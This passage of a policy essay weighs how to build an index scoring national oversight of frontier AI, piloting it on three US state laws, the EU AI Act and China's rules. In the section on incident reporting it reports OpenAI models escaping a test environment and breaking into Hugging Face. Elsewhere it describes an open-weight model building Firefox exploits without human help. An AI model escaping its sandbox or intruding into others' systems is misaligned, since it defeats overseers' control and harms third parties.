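The weights are also shares, so S doesn't change if every country's AI industry doubles in size. According to Stanford HAI, global AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If S rose from 49 to 60 in such a year, and danger grew in line with computing power, the remaining risk would rise from 51 to 132 on the same scale (3.3 × 40), even though oversight had improved. A publisher should therefore report total exposure beside the score.

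### Other ways to combine the scores

| Rule | World score | Effect of 10 more points for A | Effect of 10 more points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 63.3 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Exposure-weighted average | 49 | +7 | +1 |
| Lowest score | 40 | +10 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | +4.6 | +2.1 |
| Exposure-weighted geometric mean | 47 | +8.0 | +0.5 |

Using the lowest country score as the world's score makes sense if danger moves to the weakest regime, for example because developers relocate to escape regulation or thieves choose the laboratory with the worst security. The fact that one failure anywhere could cause a global catastrophe isn't enough to justify it. If two countries have yearly risks of 1% and 0.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.5%, and better oversight in the safer country would still lower it. The lowest score also ignores how much AI development each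 country hosts, so one small developer in a country with no oversight would bring the world's score down to 0.

A geometric mean fits the "one failure is enough" view better, provided each score is the probability that a country avoids a catastrophe over some period. If the three countries' chances are independent, the probability that all of them avoid one is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 22%. Three countries that each scored 60 would have the same chance, which is why the geometric mean is 60. But a regime score of 40 doesn't really mean a 60% chance of disaster, so the practical reason to use the geometric mean is that it limits how much one country's high score can offset another's low score.

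Ranking hosts and non-hosts separately, as NTI does for countries with and without nuclear material, is based on the assumption that the two groups have different roles. On this view, good emergency plans in other countries cannot replace the power to stop a developer, however many countries have them. If Country C had no frontier developer, A and B would have a combined weighted score of 44, and C would be ranked only on response.

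Combining two of these rules is probably best. A publisher could rank hosts and non-hosts separately, then report the hosts' exposure-weighted average alongside the lowest host score. Readers worried about developers relocating could use the lowest score, and everyone else could use the average.

### What exposure should count

A chip may be in one country, belong to a company from a second and train a model for a developer from a third. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records where companies have their headquarters and where production takes place for 137 parts of the AI supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of these parts, but only one is produced there. Four parts are produced in Vietnam, but companies based there supply only one. Neither a company's headquarters nor its production site is enough to establish that a government has control.

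A government with chips on its territory can inspect the building that houses them or cut off its power. But as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, the location of a supercomputer doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent it remotely. Chinese companies have used advanced chips outside China in this way, according to Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. The US Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice in November 2026. A weight based on location would have credited the host country with the computing power that Chinese companies rented.

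The United States has a larger share of compute when it is counted by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, so a weight based on ownership would reflect where chip owners are based more than where developers are.

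The developer's home country is probably the best basis for scoring whether a state can see, test and stop frontier AI. A government can give orders to a company subject to its laws wherever that company rents its chips, as the American order against Fable 5 showed. A home country is harder to assign to a multinational company. The United Kingdom has one notable model for 2025, and Google has 14. If a publisher credited all of Google's models to Britain because Google DeepMind is based in London, the British count could rise to 15 and the American count could fall to 45. Publishers would do better to split the weight between the country where the researchers work and the country where the parent company is based, since both governments have some power over the laboratory.

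Counting users would spread the weight much more widely. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI. Stanford HAI finds that 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States, but this higher rate does not give the Emirates more power to prevent a catastrophe. Use matters more for response, because criminals can misuse a model wherever it is available. Population may be an even better weight for response, since an attack can also hurt people who have never used AI.

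A few countries instead control essential supplies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although its American expansion began operating in 2025. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). These governments could slow the growth of frontier AI everywhere, but existing chips would keep running, and controlling a factory doesn't give anyone access to a model. If exposure were measured by chip production, the world's score would depend almost entirely on Taiwan's AI law. Control over supplies therefore belongs in a separate list.

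The choice of measure can affect incentives more than it affects the total. Suppose the United States scored 40, China 60 and everyone else 90. The world would score 51 if countries were weighted by computing power, with 72% for the United States and 10% for China, and about 53 if they were weighted by notable models. But ten more points for China would add 1 point to the world score under the first weighting and 3.3 under the second. A publisher should show the result under several measures so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice.

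### Open weights and efficient models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's home government can no longer control who runs the model. Bresnick reports that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, and that American-owned data centres using American chips serve Chinese models to users around the world. An index that weighted countries by chip location would assign this activity to the countries with the data centres, even though developers in China decided to release the models.

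Some open-weight models can already develop working cyberattacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test of GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches all their users, and the model used such fixes to work out how to attack people who hadn't yet received them. Without human help, it built web pages that could steal files from visitors using any of six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. The researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

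An index could assign all the risk from an open-weight model, including the risk from its use abroad, to the developer's home country, because that government had the last chance to prevent the release. After the release, other countries' protection depends on how they respond. Under this method, China's weight would probably be well above its 10% share of computing power.

More efficient training also makes computing power a worse measure. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns) than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several tests. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, even though China had about a seventh of America's computing power. These votes may not reflect larger differences in dangerous abilities.

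A country's share of world compute can be a misleading weight. If training a model with some dangerous ability took 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year, it would take about 3,700 chips after three years. A country with 5,000 chips, about 0.03% of today's world total, would then have enough to train the model, but its weight in the index would still be close to zero.

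Shares of computing power are therefore more useful for dangers that appear first in the largest models. For abilities that have already spread, a publisher could set a fixed threshold, such as a score on a test of cyberattack skills, and treat every country with a developer whose model exceeds it as a host. Such tests are imperfect, but they measure dangerous abilities more directly than a count of chips does.

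### American states and the European Union

An unweighted average also depends on whether the publisher counts a bloc as one entry or lists its members separately. If the United States and China each score 50 and the European Union scores 80, the average of the three is 60. If the publisher instead lists the 27 EU members, each with a score of 80, the average rises to 78. Exposure weights avoid this problem because the members' shares add up to the EU's share.

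A publisher still has to decide whose powers to score. The EU should count as one unit for powers to monitor, test and stop frontier developers, because the European Commission handles enforcement. Giving France and Latvia separate credit would count the same power twice. Member states should have their own scores for emergency response, because they run their own hospitals and police forces.

The United States should also be one unit, with a score that combines federal and state powers. Experts could rate the federal government and California separately, and the publisher could use the higher rating for each ability. If the federal government got 60 for testing and 20 for monitoring developers, and California got 10 and 50, the country would get 60 and 50. The country's score should drop if Californian officials can't pass what they learn to federal testers. Congress can override state law,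 so the publisher should also show the federal score separately.

Because the AI Act also covers foreign companies, an American developer may have duties under federal, California and EU law. The EU's small weight, based on the compute and developers it hosts, understates this influence, but adding the EU's powers to the American score would credit the United States with another government's work. A table of each authority's powers over each developer, published alongside the country scores, would be clearer.

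### Whether weighting silences most countries

A country with 0.1% of exposure could improve its score by 50 points and raise the world score by only 0.05 points. Its government might reasonably conclude from the index that it doesn't need to do anything. Governments that already see frontier safety as gatekeeping might also read the weights as a list of whose opinions count. And a catastrophe could kill people anywhere, so weights based on who creates the danger leave out most of the people who would suffer from it.

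Part of this objection comes from confusing the world's score with a country's own. The weights affect only the world's score, so a government that improves by 50 points would still see its own score rise by 50. A large weight also gives a country more responsibility for the world's score without giving it more say in decisions. Other countries could cite the exposure weights when they ask the United States and China to do better.

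The concern about victims is stronger, and a separate response score weighted by population would partly address it. India would have about 18% of the weight in that score and the United States about 4%. Poor preparation in India, Nigeria or Indonesia would lower the world's result far more than it does in an index that weights 195 countries equally.

A drawback of weighting is that journalists would probably write mostly about the two largest hosts, and smaller governments would lose some of the publicity that makes rankings persuasive. A publisher could reduce this effect by releasing the response ranking on a different day and by recording what smaller countries do to influence the hosts, such as setting safety conditions for models sold in their markets.

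## The indicators a catastrophic-risk index would need

The index needs a regime score for each country as well as exposure weights, which determine how much each score counts towards the world's total. Seeing, testing, stopping and responding are each too broad to score directly, so the nine indicators below break them into narrower items that researchers could mostly check against laws, records and events.

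### Nine indicators

A government learns what frontier developers are doing partly by making them assess severe risks and disclose the results. A fine for a missing assessment would be good evidence that this duty is enforced. Incident reports matter because a small failure can be an early sign of a larger one, and researchers could look for dated reports and records of how officials responded. Employees may be the only people who know that a developer is hiding something about an unreleased model, so the index should also cover whistleblower protection. Evidence of that protection would be investigations that began with a warning from staff, and court rulings on retaliation.

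Testing depends on the people who do it and on their access to models before release. Officials also need access during internal use, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer uses it. The dates on test reports would show how early officials got access. Researchers could also record the testing body's number of technical staff, its budget for computing power, and who can dismiss its director. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported, days before the European Union's enforcement powers began, that the evaluation unit had 36 people.

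Staffing also affects how effective a legal power is. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for an American federal law, would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. But if the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A testing body with too few engineers to meet its deadlines would therefore have little power to delay a release.

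A government's power to halt a model matters most when a test finds something alarming. The best evidence of that power is a halted release, and the next best is an exercise in which officials practise giving the order and the developer shuts the model down. The index would also need to measure the security of model weights, because a halt order can't stop a stolen copy. Mock thefts run by outsiders would be better evidence of that security than a written policy.

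Emergency plans cover what happens if these measures fail, and an exercise is again the best evidence that a plan works. Joint work with other states matters because no government controls every frontier developer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. Nobody could rely on such a pause unless governments could check one another's developers, so the index would give more credit for a joint trial of verification methods than for a signed declaration.

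| Indicator | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on frontier developers | Companies choose whether to assess severe risks | The law requires assessments and safeguards, and a regulator has penalised a developer for breaking it |
| Incident reporting | Officials learn of incidents from the news | Developers report serious incidents and near misses within days, and officials have acted on a report |
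| Whistleblower protection | A developer may dismiss someone who warns officials | All staff and contractors can warn officials, who have investigated a warning |
| Access to models | Officials see a model when the public does | Officials have tested models well before release and during internal use |
| Testing body | A small office that depends on developers' goodwill | Enough specialists and computing power for every frontier release, and a director whom ministers can't easily remove |
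| Power to delay or halt | No official can stop a model | An authority can stop training, internal use or release, and has done so or rehearsed it |
| Security of model weights | Each developer sets its own standard | The law sets a minimum, and outsiders test it with mock thefts |
| Emergency plans | The national disaster plan doesn't mention AI | Officials have practised a plan for an AI-caused crisis with hospitals, power companies and developers |
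| Joint work with other states | Officials attend meetings | Governments have tested a model together and warn one another about incidents |

As in NTI's separate rankings, countries without frontier developers would need scores only on the last two rows and on their own rules for incidents that affect them.

### Scoring rules and use separately

Most of the indices in earlier sections give full marks for a written rule. A better method would be to give each indicator up to 2 points for the rule and up to 3 for its use:

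| Points | Rule | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Voluntary, not yet in force, or with a major gap | A first step, such as a formal request for information |
| 2 | Binding, in force and without a major gap | One completed use, such as a test, a fine, a halted release or a realistic exercise |
| 3 | – | Repeated use, which someone independent has checked |

A country with perfect laws that it has never used would score 2 out of 5. Exercises have to count as use, because otherwise only governments that had faced an emergency could earn full marks for emergency response.

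Researchers should give a 0 only when they have evidence that something doesn't exist. If they can't tell, they should mark it unknown and publish a range. A country with 2 points for its rule on testing and no public information about its tests would score 2–5. This method avoids treating secrecy as weakness, but it gives a government with something to hide a reason to withhold information. Publishers could reduce that incentive by never presenting the middle of the range as the score.

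A lack of news is also more informative for some indicators than for others. If an authority ordered a popular chatbot off the market, millions of users would notice, so a lack of news is fairly good evidence that this hasn't happened. But a classified test could go unnoticed for years.

### The laws as they stand

A pilot on real law shows how these rules work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first American state law of its kind. New York's version, the RAISE Act, reached its final form in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares with the other two.

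All three define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and put their heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They also all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

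The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to services offered to the public in China and have no such threshold.

| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
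| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | As in New York | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
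| China's Interim Measures | Prompt reports of illegal content, with no fixed number of days | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | 15 August 2023 |

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California.

### Three indicators, five regimes

The table below scores each regime on three of the nine indicators as of early December 2026. In each cell, the first number is the score for the rule and the second is the score for its use.

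| Regime | Incident reporting | Access to models | Power to halt | Total out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 + unknown | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1–4 |
| New York | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Illinois | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 1 + unknown | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 4–7 |
| China | 1 + unknown | 1 + unknown | 1 + unknown | 3–12 |

California loses a point on **incident reporting** because its law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law didn't cover the break-in. New York and Illinois use the same definition. OpenAI's proposal would limit reports to incidents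 with deployed models, which might also exclude an escape during testing.

Nobody outside the state government can yet judge how well California's reporting works, because the reports are exempt from public records law and the first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. His complaint is a bad sign, but it doesn't show what else developers have reported. China's measures deal with illegal content and don't require anyone to report a model that escapes control, though its general cybersecurity rules may fill part of that gap.

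The three American states score no points on **access to models**. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Few governments have this useful information, but officials can't check the summaries without access to the models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission may demand access to a model and evaluate it, even before release. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These earn 1 point for use, because requesting information is not the same as testing a model. China requires a security assessment before many public services launch, but the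 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, and it's unclear how far officials test for dangerous abilities rather than forbidden content.

California has no **power to halt**, although that may change. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that would revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals for emergency shutdown orders and for limits on AI that designs its own successors. These are recommendations, so they earn no points until they become law. The EU can order a model off its market but doesn't seem to have done so, and the order might not apply to a model being trained in California.

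The US federal government has no law on frontier AI, but it would score 3 points on this indicator to the EU's 1. Its order against Fable 5 earns 1 point for a power limited to foreign access and 2 for a completed use of that power. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Some readers will find the higher US score perverse, since a law that everyone obeys might never need an enforcement order. The objection is fair, and the EU could answer it by running an exercise.

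### Where coders could disagree

Two careful researchers could fill in this table differently. New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. One coder could call that a licence and give it a point under power to halt. Another could withhold the point because the penalty in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A developer could ignore the rule for a year for $365,000 in penalties, less than 0.1% of the revenue that qualifies it as a large developer. The table follows the second reading, though the first is also reasonable.

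From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, who can see unredacted documents. The auditor works for a private firm and checks whether the developer has followed the law, not whether its model is dangerous. The table gives Illinois no points for official access, but someone who thinks a government can sensibly contract out its inspections might give it 1.

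The EU's deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting incidents come from a voluntary code of practice. A coder who treated the code as the normal way to comply with the AI Act could raise the EU's score for incident reporting to 2. Coders could also disagree about whether officials have access to a model that a developer uses only internally, because the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the market.

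Whistleblower protection would be just as hard to code. SB 53 forbids retaliation, but its main protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while training a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow scope to late amendments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that New York's law has no whistleblower protections. A yes-or-no question about whistleblowers would correctly score California above New York, but would also give it the same score as a state that protected everyone.

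Even simple facts need checking. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July as the date the governor signed the bill, while Latham & Watkins gives 7 July.

Most of these disputes are about where to draw a line, and a published coding guide with decided cases would settle many of them. Where coders still disagreed, the publisher could print both scores, or use a statistical model if there were enough coders.

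### The case against building one

Critics could say that nobody knows what good practice is. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the OpenAI proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) notes that loss of control has no accepted measurement. Khan adds that a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* concludes that governments should begin with disclosure and refine their rules later.

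This objection is strong against any indicator that scores the quality of a test. It is weaker against most of the nine, because an index can record whether officials tested a model, and how many days they had, without agreement on what the perfect test would be. Procedure is also less disputed than the objection suggests. CSIS found that the main frontier frameworks share basic elements, including risk assessment, mitigation and transparency, and differ more on what to govern. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that SB 53 should produce evidence for better policy while policymakers are still uncertain. An index could start with facts and add judgements about quality as that evidence arrives.

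Secrecy is a bigger problem. China's range of 3–12 in the pilot contains the EU's entire range of 4–7, so the scores can't rank the two. Adding the other six indicators would probably widen the ranges, since budgets for testing, security standards and emergency plans are often confidential. Reviewers with security clearance could confirm a few facts, but a government that doesn't want to be compared has no reason to give them access. An index of frontier oversight that reports this uncertainty might therefore be unable to rank the countries that matter most.

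A high score could also reassure people falsely. The United States topped the health security index shortly before COVID-19. A government with 40 points out of 45 could still miss the one dangerous model, and its score may stay the same even as newer models make its oversight inadequate. Scoring whether governments use their rules, as well as whether they have them, helps a little. Calling the result an oversight score instead of a safety score would also help, though headlines tend to drop such qualifications.

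Political attacks on the index seem almost certain. Newsom's announcement accuses the federal government of a "reckless failure" to create meaningful oversight, and OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Each side would use any score for California or the federal government against the other. The World Bank's experience with Doing Business suggests that the publisher would also come under pressure if the scores became influential. Publishing the evidence behind every point, along with governments' replies, would let readers check whether an attack had merit, but it wouldn't stop a government from refusing to cooperate.

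The hardest objection to answer is that an index could entrench one model of regulation. Three states have already adopted nearly the same definitions, and OpenAI proposes to make their laws the foundation of a federal one. If an index gave points for resembling SB 53, other countries would have a reason to copy the law before anyone knew whether it worked. The field is also small, so index builders would probably consult the people who helped write the rules. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify*, for example, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

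Scoring what officials can do, whatever the legal form, reduces this problem. The pilot credits a Chinese ministry's rule and an American export order as readily as a European statute. The scoring still favours one side on an important policy question. OpenAI wants federal evaluators to recommend changes but not to block a release, while Anthropic, as Khan describes it, has proposed a system in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail. Anthropic's version would score higher because the index treats the power to stop a developer as essential. That is a policy judgement, and the publisher should say so. Fixed review dates would also help. SB 53 requires a yearly assessment of whether its definitions need updating.

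### Profiles and checklists

Several of these problems come from adding up the points. A publisher could instead profile each regime, with a row for each indicator giving the rule, its latest known use, and what remains unknown. UNESCO's unranked assessments already work this way for general AI readiness. Unlike a total, a profile would show that the EU has broad powers but little experience of using them, and that the American federal government has used a blunt power at short notice. Only a few countries host frontier developers, so a minister or journalist could read every profile in an afternoon.

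The drawback is that profiles attract less attention than ranks. A minimum-standard checklist would be easier to report. It might ask whether, in the past two years, officials had:

- received a report of a serious incident or near miss within 72 hours;
- tested every new frontier model from a domestic developer before its release;
- halted a model, or practised doing so with its developer;
- held an exercise for an AI-caused emergency.

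A government would pass only if it could show all four, so a good emergency plan couldn't make up for having no testers. None of the five regimes in the pilot could publicly show that it meets the first three. A checklist is also harder to mistake for a guarantee, because readers understand that it sets only a minimum.

But a checklist depends on agreed standards even more than an index does, since someone has to decide that 72 hours is acceptable and 96 isn't. Governments might also stop improving once they passed. And a pass or fail can't show partial progress, which would discourage a government that had gone from no testers to fifty and still failed.

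The two formats make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. A publisher could put the four checklist answers at the top of each profile, marked yes, no or unknown, and leave out the total and the rank. This would give journalists something simple to report, and the publisher could still do it when half of the evidence is secret.
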